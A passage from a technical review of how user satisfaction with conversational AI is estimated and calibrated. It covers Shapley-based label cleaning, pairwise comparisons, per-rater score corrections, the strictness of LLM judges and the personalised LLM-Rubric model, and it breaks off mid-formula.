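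A year later, Liang, Liang and Yu (2021) stopped using user ratings in *HERALD*. They wrote rules that label a user's message as disengaged if, for example, the user complains or asks to stop. They then used Shapley values and a small set of expert labels to correct the rules' mistakes. On conversations with Gunrock, balanced accuracy (the average of the recall for engaged and disengaged messages) was 86.2%, compared with 80.7% when they just added the expert labels to the training data.

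Cleaning works well for mistakes that anyone can confirm by listening to the recording. In the case of one corrected label, a user had said "I don't wanna talk about movies anymore", but the speech recogniser missed "don't", so the rules labelled the user as engaged. Listening to a recording can't confirm that a user's rating of 5 should have been a 2.

Later research on data Shapley supports this distinction. *Rethinking Data Shapley for Data Selection Tasks* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2024), which shares an author with CMADE, proved that the method selects the best training data when every item is either clean or bad and replacing a bad item with a clean one never hurts. Without some structure like this, choosing between datasets by their Shapley values can be no better than guessing. Ratings from people with different preferences don't divide into clean and bad, because Carla's ratings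 improve predictions for people like her and worsen them for Ana.

Tian, Fan and colleagues (2026) explain in *Is Data Shapley Not Better than Random in Data Selection?* that a single value per item doesn't record what the item is useful for. Two items can have equal values even though one repeats what is already in the training data and the other fills a gap. Similarly, a negative value in CMADE doesn't record whether a rating was careless or came from someone with unusual preferences.

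Other filters also remove people who disagree. Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing Quality and Variation*, tested three common ones on two datasets in which earlier checks had identified 15% and 19% of the annotators as spammers. The filters often removed honest annotators with minority opinions instead of spammers. Most spammers rated much like everyone else, and the recognisable ones tended to repeat the same answer rather than answer at random. Fleisig and colleagues recommend removing fewer than 5% of annotators. *NUTMEG* (2025) similarly warns that statistical models of annotator competence treat the consensus as correct and so may discard valid minority views.

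Five is the most common score in the Gunrock data. A filter that looks for unusual ratings will therefore miss a user who says "five" without thinking, but may flag a thoughtful user who gives a 2.

### What pairwise comparison removes

Liang and colleagues argue that choosing the better of two conversations is easier than giving a number, because the rater doesn't have to keep to a consistent standard. In the rating model described earlier, Ben's severity $s$ disappears when he compares two conversations himself:

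$$(u_1 - s) - (u_2 - s) = u_1 - u_2$$

His thresholds don't matter either, because he isn't using a scale. But each perceived value $u$ still includes his preferences. In the earlier four-conversation example, Ana and Ben both prefer conversation 1 to conversation 2, while Carla prefers conversation 2. Asking for comparisons makes Ana's and Ben's answers identical, but Carla still disagrees with them.

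CMADE's training pairs are different because each combines the scores of two users, so the gap between the scores also includes the difference in how strict the users are. Suppose Ben is two points stricter than Ana. He gives conversation 1 a 3, and she gives conversation 2 a 4. The model learns from this pair that conversation 2 is better, although both users prefer conversation 1.

Such errors tend to cancel out over many random pairs, but they also tend to do so in an ordinary regression on the same ratings. The rise in accuracy from 0.640 with regression to 0.730 with pairs therefore probably has other causes. The pairwise model trains on the task that the test measures, and it skips ties. About 28% of random pairs in the Gunrock data are ties, most of them between two 5s.

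Wang and Shah (2018), in *Your 2 is My 1, Your 3 is My 9*, analysed the simplest case, in which two reviewers each score a different item and nobody knows how either uses the scale. They proved that no deterministic rule, including always choosing the item with the higher score, is guaranteed to beat a coin toss. A randomised rule does better if it usually chooses the item with the higher score, and does so more often when the gap is large. The size of the gap therefore contains some information even when the scales are unknown, which fits the finding that Gunrock's users and the experts agreed more often when the users' scores were far apart.

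The best way to test comparisons against ratings is to have the same people do both on the same items. Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, did this with 15 experts and 150 Chinese paintings. The experts agreed more on the ranking with comparisons than with ratings, with a Kendall's W (which runs from 0 to 1) of 0.795 versus 0.697. With five experts per painting, the average rank correlation between two experts was about 0.74 for comparisons and 0.62 for ratings.

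Severity can't explain much of that improvement, since Kendall's W uses only rankings. Comparisons may have helped because they can separate two paintings that would both get a 4. The researchers also collected more comparisons (45,900) than ratings (3,750), but the advantage remained when they equalised the numbers.

Pairwise comparisons show which option a person prefers, but not whether either option is good. If Ana prefers one travel plan to another, she may like both or neither. The painting study solved this by using the ratings that experts agreed on to set the scale, and comparisons to determine the order. An estimator meant to find dissatisfied users needs a similar reference point.

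Comparisons are also harder to collect for whole conversations than for single replies, because a user must have both conversations before choosing between them. *Human Evaluation of Conversations is an Open Problem* (Smith, Hsu and colleagues, 2022) compared five ways of having crowdworkers evaluate chatbots and found no overall winner. Choosing between replies worked well when one chatbot's replies clearly fitted the conversation better. Comparing whole conversations better revealed patterns such as average reply length. Rating one chatbot at a time worked well for chatbots that differed only slightly in quality.

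When a language model makes the comparison, the order of the responses also affects the result. In *Ask Which, Not How Good*, systems won 8.6 percentage points more often when their responses came first.

Users' differing preferences still affect pairwise comparisons, such as those on Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose between two language models' responses. The site ranks models with the Bradley–Terry model, which uses the same formula as CMADE but has one number for each language model. *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* (2026) explains that fitting a single Bradley–Terry model treats differences between users as noise around a shared ranking. If half of all users always prefer model X and the other half always prefer model Y, each model wins 50% of the time, just as it would if nobody could tell them apart. *Pluralistic Leaderboards*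 (2026) constructs a larger example in which two different sets of preferences produce the same overall ranking, but the top three models include everyone's favourite under only one set.

*Personalized Benchmarking* (2026) fitted a separate ranking for each of 115 active Chatbot Arena users. Under the Bradley–Terry method, these rankings had an average Spearman correlation of only 0.043 with the overall ranking. Some of this disagreement probably comes from having too few votes per user, because the result depended heavily on the method. The correlation with the overall ranking was statistically significant for 9.6% of users under Bradley–Terry, compared with 42.6% under Elo, a chess rating system that updates scores after each comparison.

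### How skewed labels hide failures

*CAUSE* tested in 2024 whether estimators trained on skewed labels can still find dissatisfied users. The study, reprinted in the thesis *Evaluation of bias and robustness in search and conversational systems* (Abolghasemi, 2026), uses two of the English collections in USS, MultiWOZ and SGD, and counts only scores of 1 and 2 as dissatisfied. The MultiWOZ test set has 811 satisfied turns and 40 dissatisfied ones. This skew comes from outside annotators giving mostly 3s rather than users giving mostly 5s.

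To get more dissatisfied turns, the researchers had GPT-4 rewrite the system's last response in each test example to flip the satisfaction label. In one example, the system originally says that a guest house welcomes children, and in the rewrite it says it doesn't know. Two annotators checked each result, and a third settled disagreements. On MultiWOZ, 64% of the rewrites succeeded, which gave a second test set of 524 dissatisfied and 19 satisfied turns.

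BERT, trained on the original skewed data, classified 95.3% of the original test set correctly but only 3.5% of the rewritten one, the same scores a model would get by always answering "satisfied". ASAP, a specialised estimator that tracks how satisfaction changes from turn to turn, fell from 95.0% to 4.2%. Two general language models, whose prompts contained one satisfied and one dissatisfied example, improved: Zephyr from 73.8% to 89.0%, and Mistral from 80.1% to 82.3%. Abolghasemi concludes that language models are more robust when the share of dissatisfied turns rises.

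The published accuracy and recall figures also make it possible to work out how many turns each model got right.

| Estimator | Original dissatisfied turns found (of 40) | Satisfied turns wrongly flagged (of 811) | Rewritten dissatisfied turns found (of 524) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| ASAP | 19 | 22 | 14 |
| Zephyr | 15 | 198 | 465 |
| Mistral | 12 | 141 | 429 |

Zephyr detected 89% of the failures that GPT-4 had written but only 38% of the original ones, so GPT-4's versions were probably more obvious. ASAP detected nearly half of the original failures but hardly any of the ones GPT-4 had written. Only the last response had changed, so ASAP may have relied mostly on the earlier part of the conversation.

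Repeating each dissatisfied training example ten times helped BERT a little, and it then found 7 of the 40 original failures. The repetition balances the data but adds no new kinds of failure to learn from.

For a company whose conversations resemble the original test set, the false alarms matter most. ASAP flagged 41 turns there, of which 19 (46%) were dissatisfied. Zephyr flagged 213, of which 15 (7%) were dissatisfied.

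## Correcting for how strictly a person scores

CMADE tends to delete a strict user's ratings, but other methods keep them and correct for the strictness. Analysts remove each user's strictness from the ratings when they compare assistants, and add it to the estimator's output when they want to predict the score that user will give.

### Two meanings of calibration

Researchers call both corrections "calibration". *Scale calibration* means adjusting predicted scores to match how a given person uses the rating scale, for example by subtracting a point for Ben. *Probability calibration* means that outcomes predicted with probability $p$ occur in a fraction $p$ of cases. If an estimator gives each of 100 conversations a 70% chance of satisfying the user, about 70 of those users should be satisfied.

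The usual measure of probability calibration is expected calibration error (ECE). It groups predictions into bins $B_m$ by the probability of the most likely answer, and compares each bin's accuracy with its average confidence:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_m \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\big|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\big|$$

This assumes that every item has a right answer. In *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree*, Baan, Aziz and colleagues (2022) examine what happens when people disagree and the majority's answer counts as right. Suppose that each conversation would satisfy 60% of users, and an estimator correctly gives each a 60% chance. The majority label is always "satisfied", so the estimator has an accuracy of 100%, a confidence of 60% and an ECE of 0.40. To bring the ECE to zero, it would have to predict 100%, which would be wrong for 40% of users.

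Baan and colleagues confirmed this on a dataset in which each item has 100 human judgments of whether one sentence follows from another. An "oracle" that reproduced the human vote shares exactly had an ECE of 0.25. An ordinary classifier had a better ECE, 0.14, although it matched the majority only 74% of the time. Temperature scaling, which divides a model's raw outputs by a constant before converting them to probabilities, reduced the classifier's ECE to 0.03. But the average distance between its probabilities $f_c$ and the human shares $\pi_c$, measured as $\tfrac{1}{2}\sum_c |f_c - \pi_c|$, fell only from 0.26 to 0.22. Earlier annotators had disagreed on the items in this dataset, so the problem would be smaller on ordinary data.

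The objection applies to satisfaction estimators tested on majority labels from outside annotators. Testing against individual ratings avoids the objection, since about 60 of the 100 users in the example would report being satisfied. Hashemi and colleagues compared their model's probabilities with individual judges' scores, and a smoothed version of ECE was below 0.05 for each of the four possible scores.

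Even then, an estimator can be well calibrated over a group without being well calibrated for each member. If Ana is satisfied with 90% of such conversations and Ben with 30%, an estimator that predicts 60% for both is perfectly calibrated over the pair, but its predictions are too low for Ana and too high for Ben.

### Shifting and stretching scores

The simplest way to take severity out of ratings is to subtract each rater's own average:

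$$y'_{ij} = y_{ij} - \bar{y}_j$$

In the earlier example with four conversations, Ana's scores of 5, 4, 5 and 3 and Ben's scores of 4, 3, 4 and 2 both become 0.75, −0.25, 0.75 and −1.25. Carla's scores of 3, 5, 3 and 4 become −0.75, 1.25, −0.75 and 0.25, so she still ranks the conversations differently from Ana and Ben.

Standardising also divides by the rater's standard deviation $\sigma_j$, to correct for how widely the rater spreads scores:

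$$z_{ij} = \frac{y_{ij} - \bar{y}_j}{\sigma_j}$$

Standardising converts one user's scores of 4, 4, 5 and 5 and another's scores of 1, 1, 5 and 5 to the same values: −1, −1, 1 and 1. This is right if the first user felt just as strongly as the second but used fewer points of the scale to show it. But if all four of the first user's conversations were good, standardising makes a small difference look large. The formula also fails for anyone who has given only one score, or the same score every time.

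To adjust predictions instead, the analyst runs the calculation the other way:

$$\tilde{y}_i = \mu_u + \sigma_u\,\frac{\hat{y}_i - m}{s}$$

Here $\hat{y}_i$ is the raw prediction, $m$ and $s$ are the mean and standard deviation of the raw predictions, and $\mu_u$ and $\sigma_u$ are those of the user's past scores.

Wang and colleagues use a version without the stretching, called mean-shift calibration. They apply it to a block of turns, meaning all of one user's turns in one type of task, such as travel planning:

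$$\tilde{y}_i = \text{clip}_{1,5}\Big(\text{round}\big(\hat{y}_i + \mu_u - \bar{\hat{y}}\big)\Big)$$

where $\bar{\hat{y}}$ is the average raw prediction in the block and $\mu_u$ is the user's average score in the other types of task. Clipping keeps the result between 1 and 5. This can erase differences at the top of the scale. For a user with a past average of 4.8, raw predictions of 3, 4 and 5 become 4, 5 and 5.

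### Matching the user's past scores

CDF calibration, named after the cumulative distribution function, copies the whole distribution of a user's past scores and not just its average. It ranks the $n$ predictions in a block from lowest to highest, starting at zero, and converts each rank into a position in the user's history:

$$\tilde{y}_i = F_u^{-1}\!\left(\frac{\text{rank}(\hat{y}_i) + 0.5}{n}\right)$$

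$F_u^{-1}(p)$ is the lowest score for which at least a share $p$ of the user's past scores are that low or lower.

Suppose a user's past scores are 2, 2, 3, 4 and 4. An estimator gives raw scores of 2, 3 and 4 to three responses from assistant A, and 3, 4 and 5 to three from assistant B. A's three ranks correspond to shares of 0.17, 0.50 and 0.83. Forty per cent of the past scores are 2, 60% are 3 or lower and all are 4 or lower, so A's corrected scores are 2, 3 and 4. B's responses have the same three ranks, so they also get 2, 3 and 4, and the correction removes B's one-point advantage.

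Mean-shift does the same. The user's past average is 3, so A's scores don't change and each of B's drops by one point. Both methods make the block's scores resemble the user's past scores, whichever assistant wrote the responses.

The solution is to set the correction before looking at either assistant. The analyst first runs the estimator on the five turns that the user has already rated. Suppose it predicts 3, 3, 4, 5 and 5 where the user gave 2, 2, 3, 4 and 4, so each prediction is one point too high. The analyst keeps these predictions as a fixed reference, finds where each new raw score falls among them, counting half of any ties, and reads off the user's score at the same position. A raw 4 is higher than two of the five predictions and equal to one, which puts it at 50%, and the user's score at 50% is a 3. In the same way, a raw 5 becomes a 4 and a raw 3 becomes a 2. A fixed version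 of mean-shift subtracts the one-point error from every raw score.

| Correction | Assistant A | Assistant B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2, 3, 4 | 3, 4, 5 |
| Mean-shift within the block | 2, 3, 4 | 2, 3, 4 |
| CDF within the block | 2, 3, 4 | 2, 3, 4 |
| Fixed mean-shift | 1, 2, 3 | 2, 3, 4 |
| Fixed reference CDF | 2, 2, 3 | 2, 3, 4 |

Either fixed correction always maps a given raw score to the same corrected score, so B stays ahead. Methods that copy past scores, such as the reference CDF, can only predict scores the user has given before. This user has never given a 1, so A's lowest response gets a 2 even though it scored below everything in the reference.

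Wang and colleagues use the within-block version when they test their evaluator against users' ratings, and a reference CDF when they compare language models. The model comparison covers 300 turns across 180 combinations of user and task, an average of fewer than two turns each. Ranking within such small blocks would make the comparison meaningless, because a block with one turn always gets the user's median score, however good the response was. Within-block methods are also unsuitable for live monitoring, since they need all the predictions in a block before they can correct the first.

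Tied predictions weaken rank mapping further. Suppose the estimator gives five responses a 4 each, and the user's history is again 2, 2, 3, 4 and 4. If the program breaks the ties arbitrarily, responses with identical predictions receive different scores for no reason. If tied responses share a rank, all five become a 3, which removes the spread that the method was meant to copy. An LLM judge that answers in whole numbers produces many ties. Averaging the possible scores, weighted by the probability the judge gives each one, as Hashemi and colleagues do, gives finer values and fewer ties.

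Copying the spread of a user's scores also has a cost in accuracy. If predictions have the same mean and the same variance $\sigma^2$ as the true scores, and correlate with them at $r$, the mean squared error is

$$2\sigma^2(1 - r)$$

Predicting the average every time gives a squared error of $\sigma^2$, which is smaller than the error of the wider-spread predictions unless $r$ is above 0.5. At a correlation of 0.36, which Wang and colleagues' evaluator reached, the wider-spread predictions would have a squared error 28% larger than the constant prediction. But a constant prediction would flag either all of this user's turns as dissatisfied or none, so the wider-spread predictions can still be more useful for finding failures.

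### Learning the correction from rated examples

CDF calibration treats the user's scores and the estimator's predictions as two separate lists. Suppose the estimator had predicted 5, 5, 4, 3 and 3 for the turns that the user rated 2, 2, 3, 4 and 4. Its predictions would be exactly backwards, but both lists would contain the same numbers as before, so the reference CDF would not change.

Isotonic regression avoids this by using the pairs. For each rater $j$, it looks for a function $g_j$ that never decreases and comes as close as possible to the rater's scores:

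$$\min_{g_j\ \text{non-decreasing}} \sum_i \big(y_{ij} - g_j(\hat{y}_i)\big)^2$$

The standard algorithm starts with the rater's average score at each prediction level and merges neighbouring levels wherever a higher prediction has a lower average score. If predictions of 2, 3, 4 and 5 have average scores of 2, 4, 3 and 5, the middle two scores are in the wrong order, so the algorithm replaces both with their average, 3.5. For the estimator that was a point too high, the fitted function turns 3, 4 and 5 into 2, 3 and 4. For the backwards estimator, the algorithm merges all the levels and predicts 3 for every turn, which correctly treats the predictions as useless for this user.

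Isotonic regression can fit almost any rising function, so it can correct for someone who uses only the top of the scale as well as someone who avoids the extremes. It also fits chance variation when a rater has given only a few scores. Hashemi and colleagues had an average of 31 dialogues per judge. They applied isotonic regression to a model with no other judge-specific parameters, to restore each judge's use of the scale but not how that judge weighs different qualities. This recovered part of the accuracy the model had lost.

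### Estimating strictness from few scores

A rater's average is unreliable when based on two or three scores. Bayesian methods therefore start by assuming the rater is typical, and rely less on that assumption as more scores come in.

*Importance of Search and Evaluation Strategies in Neural Dialogue Modeling* (Kulikov and Miller, 2018) applied such a method to chatbot conversations. The study used one trained language model and changed only how it chose its words. Greedy search takes the most likely next word each time, beam search develops several candidate sentences at once, and iterative beam search repeats beam search while avoiding sentences it has already explored. Crowdworkers talked to a randomly chosen version of the chatbot or to another person, and rated each conversation from 1 to 4. The study collected about 50 conversations per condition from 41 crowdworkers.

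The model assumes that the score annotator $j$ gives to version $i$ is the sum of the version's quality $M_i$, the annotator's offset $B_j$ and chance:

$$S_{ij} \sim \mathcal{N}(M_i + B_j,\ 1), \qquad B_j \sim \mathcal{N}(0, 1)$$

$\mathcal{N}(a, 1)$ is a normal distribution with mean $a$ and variance 1. A lenient annotator has a positive offset, whereas a positive severity means a strict one. The quality $M_i$ is also normally distributed with variance 1, around a mean that could lie anywhere from 1 to 4. A sampling algorithm finds the combinations of qualities and offsets that best fit the observed scores.

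| Version | Raw average | Calibrated score |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy search | 2.56 | 2.30 ± 0.24 |
| Beam search | 2.67 | 2.70 ± 0.27 |
| Iterative beam search | 2.80 | 2.67 ± 0.23 |
| Human partner | 3.62 | 3.37 ± 0.22 |

The correction widened the gap between greedy and beam search from 0.11 to 0.40 points, and the apparent lead of iterative beam search disappeared. Kulikov and Miller conclude that greedy search is significantly worse. If the errors in the two calibrated scores were independent, the gap of 0.40 would be only slightly larger than its uncertainty of 0.36. The two scores probably share some error, because the same annotators rated several versions, so the evidence for a difference may be somewhat stronger.

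This correction is credible because annotators talked to randomly assigned versions, so a low average was unlikely to come from consistently getting the worst one. An annotator's offset still reflects more than how strictly they score, because they wrote half of each conversation and so affected its quality.

The assumption about $B_j$ produces shrinkage, which means pulling uncertain estimates towards the average. If the qualities were known, the estimated offset after $n$ scores would be

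$$\hat{B}_j = \frac{n}{n + \sigma^2/\tau^2}\ \bar{r}_j$$

where $\bar{r}_j$ is the average difference between the annotator's scores and the qualities of the versions, $\sigma^2$ is the variance of chance and $\tau^2$ is the variance of offsets between annotators. Kulikov and Miller set both variances to 1, so an annotator with one score gets half of the apparent offset and an annotator with nine gets 90%.

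A variance of 1 implies that about a third of annotators are at least a full point stricter or more lenient than average, on a scale only three points wide. If annotators differ less than that, the model corrects too much. When there are enough annotators, analysts can estimate the variance from the data instead of guessing. *Dialogue Natural Language Inference* (2018) uses the same model with the same variances. *Multi-Turn Beam Search for Neural Dialogue Modeling* (2019) reuses the approach for 1,516 dialogues rated by 332 annotators. Shrinkage matters there because each annotator rated fewer than five dialogues on average.

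For users who rate their own conversations, shrinkage should be stronger, because nobody knows how good each conversation was. With the invented variances used earlier, severity has a variance of 0.25 and everything else adds up to 1, so the ratio is 4 and a user's offset gets a weight of $n/(n+4)$. If all users together average 4, the user with past scores of 2, 2, 3, 4 and 4 has an apparent offset of −1. The weight is 5/9, and the best estimate of this user's long-run average is 3.44. Mean-shift calibration would use 3, because it applies the full offset even with only five scores. A weight of 90% would take 36 ratings.

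### Rescaling from written explanations

All of these methods treat equal scores from the same person as equivalent. But a person may give one 3 for a minor complaint and another for a serious one, and a written comment can reveal which. In *Using Natural Language Explanations to Rescale Human Judgments*, Wadhwa, Chen and colleagues (2023) had eight crowdworkers judge whether answers to questions about news articles were complete, missing minor information, missing major information or missing everything. The crowdworkers made 12,600 judgments in total and explained each one.

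GPT-4 then used the article, the label, the explanation and a scoring rubric to convert the judgment to a score from 0 to 100. The rubric deducts 5 to 30 points for missing minor details and at least 40 for missing a major part. The two extreme labels always became 100 and 0. To test the method, three experts rescaled 145 judgments using the same rubric. The table shows the average distance from the experts' mean score, in points.

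| Method | Missing minor | Missing major | All labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed values of 100, 70, 30 and 0 | 15.1 | 12.8 | 10.1 |
| GPT-4's average score for each label | 8.7 | 14.1 | 8.4 |
| GPT-4's score for each judgment | 7.9 | 14.4 | 8.1 |

Most of the improvement came from spacing the four labels better, which needs only one number per label. Reading each explanation individually reduced the overall error by another 0.3 points. It helped rank the answers labelled as missing minor information, where GPT-4's scores had a rank correlation of 0.45 with the experts' scores. For major omissions the correlation was only 0.20, but the experts also hardly agreed with each other on those answers.

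Rescaling didn't make the crowdworkers agree more. The average rank correlation between pairs of workers was 0.33 before and 0.32 after. Wadhwa and colleagues consider this a good result because they wanted to preserve genuine disagreement. It also means that differences in how the crowdworkers used the labels were not the main reason they disagreed.

For satisfaction ratings, the method could separate Ben's 3 for a missing price from his 3 for a wrong train time. But it would need a comment with every rating, and few users even give a score. It would also score comments by the rubric's standards instead of the user's. If Ana and Ben both write "no prices", GPT-4 may give them the same score even though Ben has a tight budget and minds much more. Wadhwa and colleagues also assume that each question has a correct answer that annotators can identify, but satisfaction has no such answer.

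### Correcting the language model's own strictness

An LLM judge used as the estimator has its own level of strictness. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) had 12 language models score 977 Portuguese essays written for Brazil's national secondary-school exam, and 11 of them score 1,400 English essays. On the Portuguese essays, the average scores of the strictest and most lenient judges differed by 219 points on a 1,000-point scale. Yet all the judges' scores correlated similarly with human scores (0.47 to 0.56), so someone choosing a judge by correlation would not notice the difference. On the English essays, the judges' averages were spread over 15 to 33% of the scale, while two trained people differed by about 1%.

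*Judging the Judges*, presented at a conference in April 2026, reports that a language model matched a human expert's overall severity on an English writing assessment. Other comparisons do find a gap, so a developer has to measure the severity of the particular judge being used.

A correction can also go out of date when a newer model replaces an older one. Severity changed in all five of Sunkavalli's comparisons between an older and a newer model, by up to 133 points. Across 33 models, Sachdeva and Boudol found that more capable ones tended to have a higher threshold for labelling a comment hateful (a correlation of 0.52). Severity also depends on the instructions. In *AI Rater Discrimination Depends on Scoring Protocol in Complex Clinical Decision-Making* (2026), changing the scoring protocol moved four models' average scores by different amounts, from 22 to 46 points out of 100.

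Sunkavalli tested a correction similar to the fixed reference described above. The judge scores a set of essays that already have human scores, and the analyst uses the differences between the two to correct the judge's later scores. Between 30 and 100 essays were enough to remove most of the error that this correction can remove. Switching to a newer model would have made students' scores appear to drop by 133 points without the correction, compared with 0.1 points with it. A company that updates its satisfaction judge could see a similar false drop in its satisfaction scores. Rescoring a fixed set of 20 essays detected four of the five changes in severity.

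Repeating the same request and averaging the answers made each judge more consistent but did not change how strictly it scored. Anchoring to human scores did not remove the judges' disagreements about which essays were better.

### When past scores mislead

New users have no past scores, so with shrinkage their offset starts at zero and the estimator predicts what it would for an average user, which is a reasonable default. If they agreed to rate two reference conversations, those ratings would give a first estimate of their offset.

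For other users, the history may not resemble the conversation that needs a score. Suppose someone has mostly asked for recipes, giving an average score of 4.6, and then plans a trip with an assistant that gets the train times wrong. The estimator predicts 2, 3 and 4, which flags two dissatisfied turns. Mean-shift within the block raises these predictions to 4, 5 and 5, so neither turn is flagged. A fixed correction would still flag both, as long as the estimator is equally far off on recipes and on travel. Wang and colleagues expect past scores to be most useful within one family of tasks, and all four types of task in their data involve planning. A history is also misleading if it contains only the conversations that disappointed the user, as Dev's did.

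A correction that never reverses the order of two predictions cannot represent a user whose preferences differ from those the estimator learned. Suppose an estimator trained on Ana's scores predicts 5, 4, 5 and 3 for the four conversations, while Carla gives them 3, 5, 3 and 4. Before rounding, mean-shift changes the predictions to 4.5, 3.5, 4.5 and 2.5. Their average now matches Carla's, but each prediction is off by 1.5 points and the correlation with her scores is still −0.64. Isotonic regression has smaller errors, but only because it predicts Carla's average, 3.75, for all four conversations and so no longer ranks them.

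## Learning how each judge weighs the qualities of a response

An estimator can represent preferences like Carla's by measuring several qualities of a conversation separately and learning how much each matters to her. LLM-Rubric, which Hashemi and colleagues presented in 2024, does this for the people who rate dialogues, whom they call judges. They describe judges as differing in what they like, how they combine those preferences, and how they turn the result into a number, and LLM-Rubric is designed to capture all three differences.

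### From nine answers to one judge's score

A language model reads the dialogue and answers nine multiple-choice questions about it. One asks for a rating of overall satisfaction from 1 to 4. Four are about sources: whether the reference documents could answer the user's questions, how many claims have a citation, how many citations support their claims, and whether better sources were available. The other four ask whether the assistant sounds natural, repeats itself, keeps its answers short, and needs a reasonable number of turns.

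The researchers ask each question in a separate request so that one answer can't influence another. They record the probability the model assigns to each possible answer, not just its top choice. Eight questions have four possible answers and one has three, which makes 35 probabilities.

A small neural network converts this list, $x$, into a prediction for a particular judge $a$:

$$z_1 = \sigma\big((W_1 + W_1^a)[1; x]\big)$$

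$$z_2 = \sigma\big((W_2 + W_2^a)[1; z_1]\big)$$

$$\hat{p}_a = \text{softmax}\big((V + V^a)[1; z_2]\big)$$

The weights $W_1$, $W_2$ and $V$ are the same for every judge, while $W_1^a$, $W_2^a$ and $V^a$ are specific to judge $a$. The 1 in front of each list lets the network add a constant. Without the nonlinear function $\sigma$, the layers would reduce to a single weighted sum. Softmax turns the final numbers into probabilities for the scores 1 to 4. If these are 5%, 15%, 45% and 35%, the predicted score is their weighted average, 3.1.

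To illustrate what the personal weights do, suppose a simplified model has no hidden layers and only two qualities, with shared weights of 0.45 for conciseness and 0.55 for citations. Ana's personal weights add 0.25 to conciseness and subtract 0.25 from citations, and Carla's do the opposite.

| Response | Conciseness | Citations | Shared weights only | Ana | Carla |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short, no citations | 4 | 1 | 2.35 | 3.1 | 1.6 |
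| Long, every claim cited | 2 | 4 | 3.1 | 2.6 | 3.6 |

The shared weights put the long response first for everybody, which is wrong for Ana. Her personal weights reverse the order.

In the full network, the personal weights in the early layers can capture which qualities a judge likes and how the judge combines them. Those in the last layer can also shift and stretch the scores. Training doesn't separate these effects, so we can't tell from the fitted weights how much of a judge's low score comes from severity.

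Training has two phases. In the first, the network learns to predict each judge's answers to all nine questions, using a separate last layer for each question. It maximises

$$\sum \log \hat{p}_a(y)$$

over the answers $y$ that the judges gave. In the second phase, it continues with the satisfaction answers alone. The first phase gives the network nine times as many answers to learn from, and a judge's views on conciseness may help to predict that judge's satisfaction.

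Even so, each judge supplies little data. The average judge gave fewer than 300 answers, but the smallest network that Hashemi and colleagues tried has 855 weights per judge, if its input is the full list of 35 probabilities. (Their printed equation allows for only nine inputs, apparently by mistake.) The researchers stop training early to avoid fitting chance variation.

### Results on real conversations

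For training, the researchers used the 250 synthetic dialogues mentioned earlier, each with three ratings. The dialogues were about Microsoft's Azure cloud service, and gpt-3.5-turbo had written both sides. All 24 judges were professional annotators. The researchers dropped nine of the 750 questionnaires, leaving 741, because the judge had said the text wasn't a conversation between a user and an assistant.

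For the final test, 13 of the same judges talked to three versions of an assistant and rated their own conversations, 223 in total. The network therefore learned from scores the judges gave as outside annotators and had to predict the scores they gave as participants.

| Method | RMSE | Pearson correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Average training score for every dialogue | 0.82 | undefined |
| The language model's own satisfaction score | 0.901 | 0.143 |
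| The same, with personal weights | 0.784 | 0.211 |
| LLM-Rubric without personal weights | 0.601 | 0.198 |
| LLM-Rubric | 0.422 | 0.350 |

The language model's own score had a higher RMSE than a constant prediction. Adding either personal weights or the eight extra questions raised the correlation slightly (by 0.068 and 0.055), while adding both raised it by 0.207, more than the two separate gains combined. You would expect this if judges weigh the extra qualities differently.

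These correlations pool all 13 judges, so some of the gain could come from learning each judge's average. Hashemi and colleagues don't report within-user agreement, which would show whether it does. But the version with personal weights and only the satisfaction question can also learn those averages, and it reached only 0.211, so averages alone probably don't explain the whole gain.

Both training phases contributed. Without the first, the correlation fell to 0.226, and without the second, to 0.249. Leaving out the question about redundancy made almost no difference (0.348), but leaving out the one about how many claims have a citation reduced the correlation to 0.075. Oddly, this network with eight questions did much worse than one with only the satisfaction question. The network may be unstable with this little data.

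The synthetic dialogues gave a slightly higher correlation, 0.401, but they are an easier test. One of the five methods for generating them used no reference documents, and its dialogues averaged 2.3 for satisfaction, compared with about 3.0 for the rest. The network can identify these dialogues because their probabilities for the citation questions are all set to zero. Based on the published averages and standard deviations, identifying them would be enough to produce a correlation of about 0.3. It would have been almost no help in the real conversations, where the version without documents scored only slightly lower than the others (2.67 against 2.80).

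### How much is scale use and how much is weighting

In a further experiment, Hashemi and colleagues gave the network both the language model's answers to the eight other questions and the judge's own. They call this version an oracle because, in practice, nobody has the judge's answers for a new dialogue. It shows how much personal weights still matter when the network has the judge's own assessment of each quality.

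| Version of the oracle | Correlation, real | Correlation, synthetic |
|---|---|---|
| Full | 0.717 | 0.611 |
| Without personal weights | 0.582 | 0.476 |
| Without personal weights, but with isotonic regression for each judge | 0.650 | 0.521 |

Isotonic regression, which corrects only for how each judge uses the rating scale, recovered half of the correlation lost by removing personal weights in the real conversations (0.068 of 0.135) and a third in the synthetic ones. The rest of the loss is probably due to differences in how judges weigh the qualities of a response, although a curve fitted to about 30 ratings per judge won't correct scale use perfectly.

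The oracle also understates how much an ordinary estimator needs personal weights. A strict judge is likely to give low marks for conciseness and naturalness as well as for satisfaction, so the judge's own answers already reflect that strictness. Without personal weights, the oracle lost 19% of its correlation on real conversations, and the ordinary estimator lost 43%.

Another version had no personal weights and replaced the judge's own answers with those of the other people who had rated the same dialogue. On the synthetic dialogues, its correlation was 0.362, compared with 0.476 when the answers were the judge's own. After isotonic regression corrected for scale use, the correlations rose to 0.482 and 0.521. The correction closed about two thirds of the gap, which suggests that the judge's own answers had helped mostly by showing how strict the judge was. The judges may have seen the dialogues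 in fairly similar ways.

High correlations between a judge's satisfaction and their own answers about these qualities don't prove that the qualities caused the satisfaction, because someone who enjoyed a conversation may answer every question about it generously.

### Two results that cannot both be right

Hashemi and colleagues conclude that LLM-Rubric explains about three quarters of the variance in satisfaction scores. A constant prediction has an RMSE of 0.82 on both sets of dialogues. LLM-Rubric roughly halves this, to 0.396 on the synthetic set and 0.422 on the real one, which reduces the squared error to about a quarter.

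However, a low correlation limits how small the error can be. The mean squared error of any set of predictions is

$$\text{MSE} = (\bar{\hat{y}} - \bar{y})^2 + (\sigma_{\hat{y}} - r\sigma_y)^2 + (1 - r^2)\,\sigma_y^2$$

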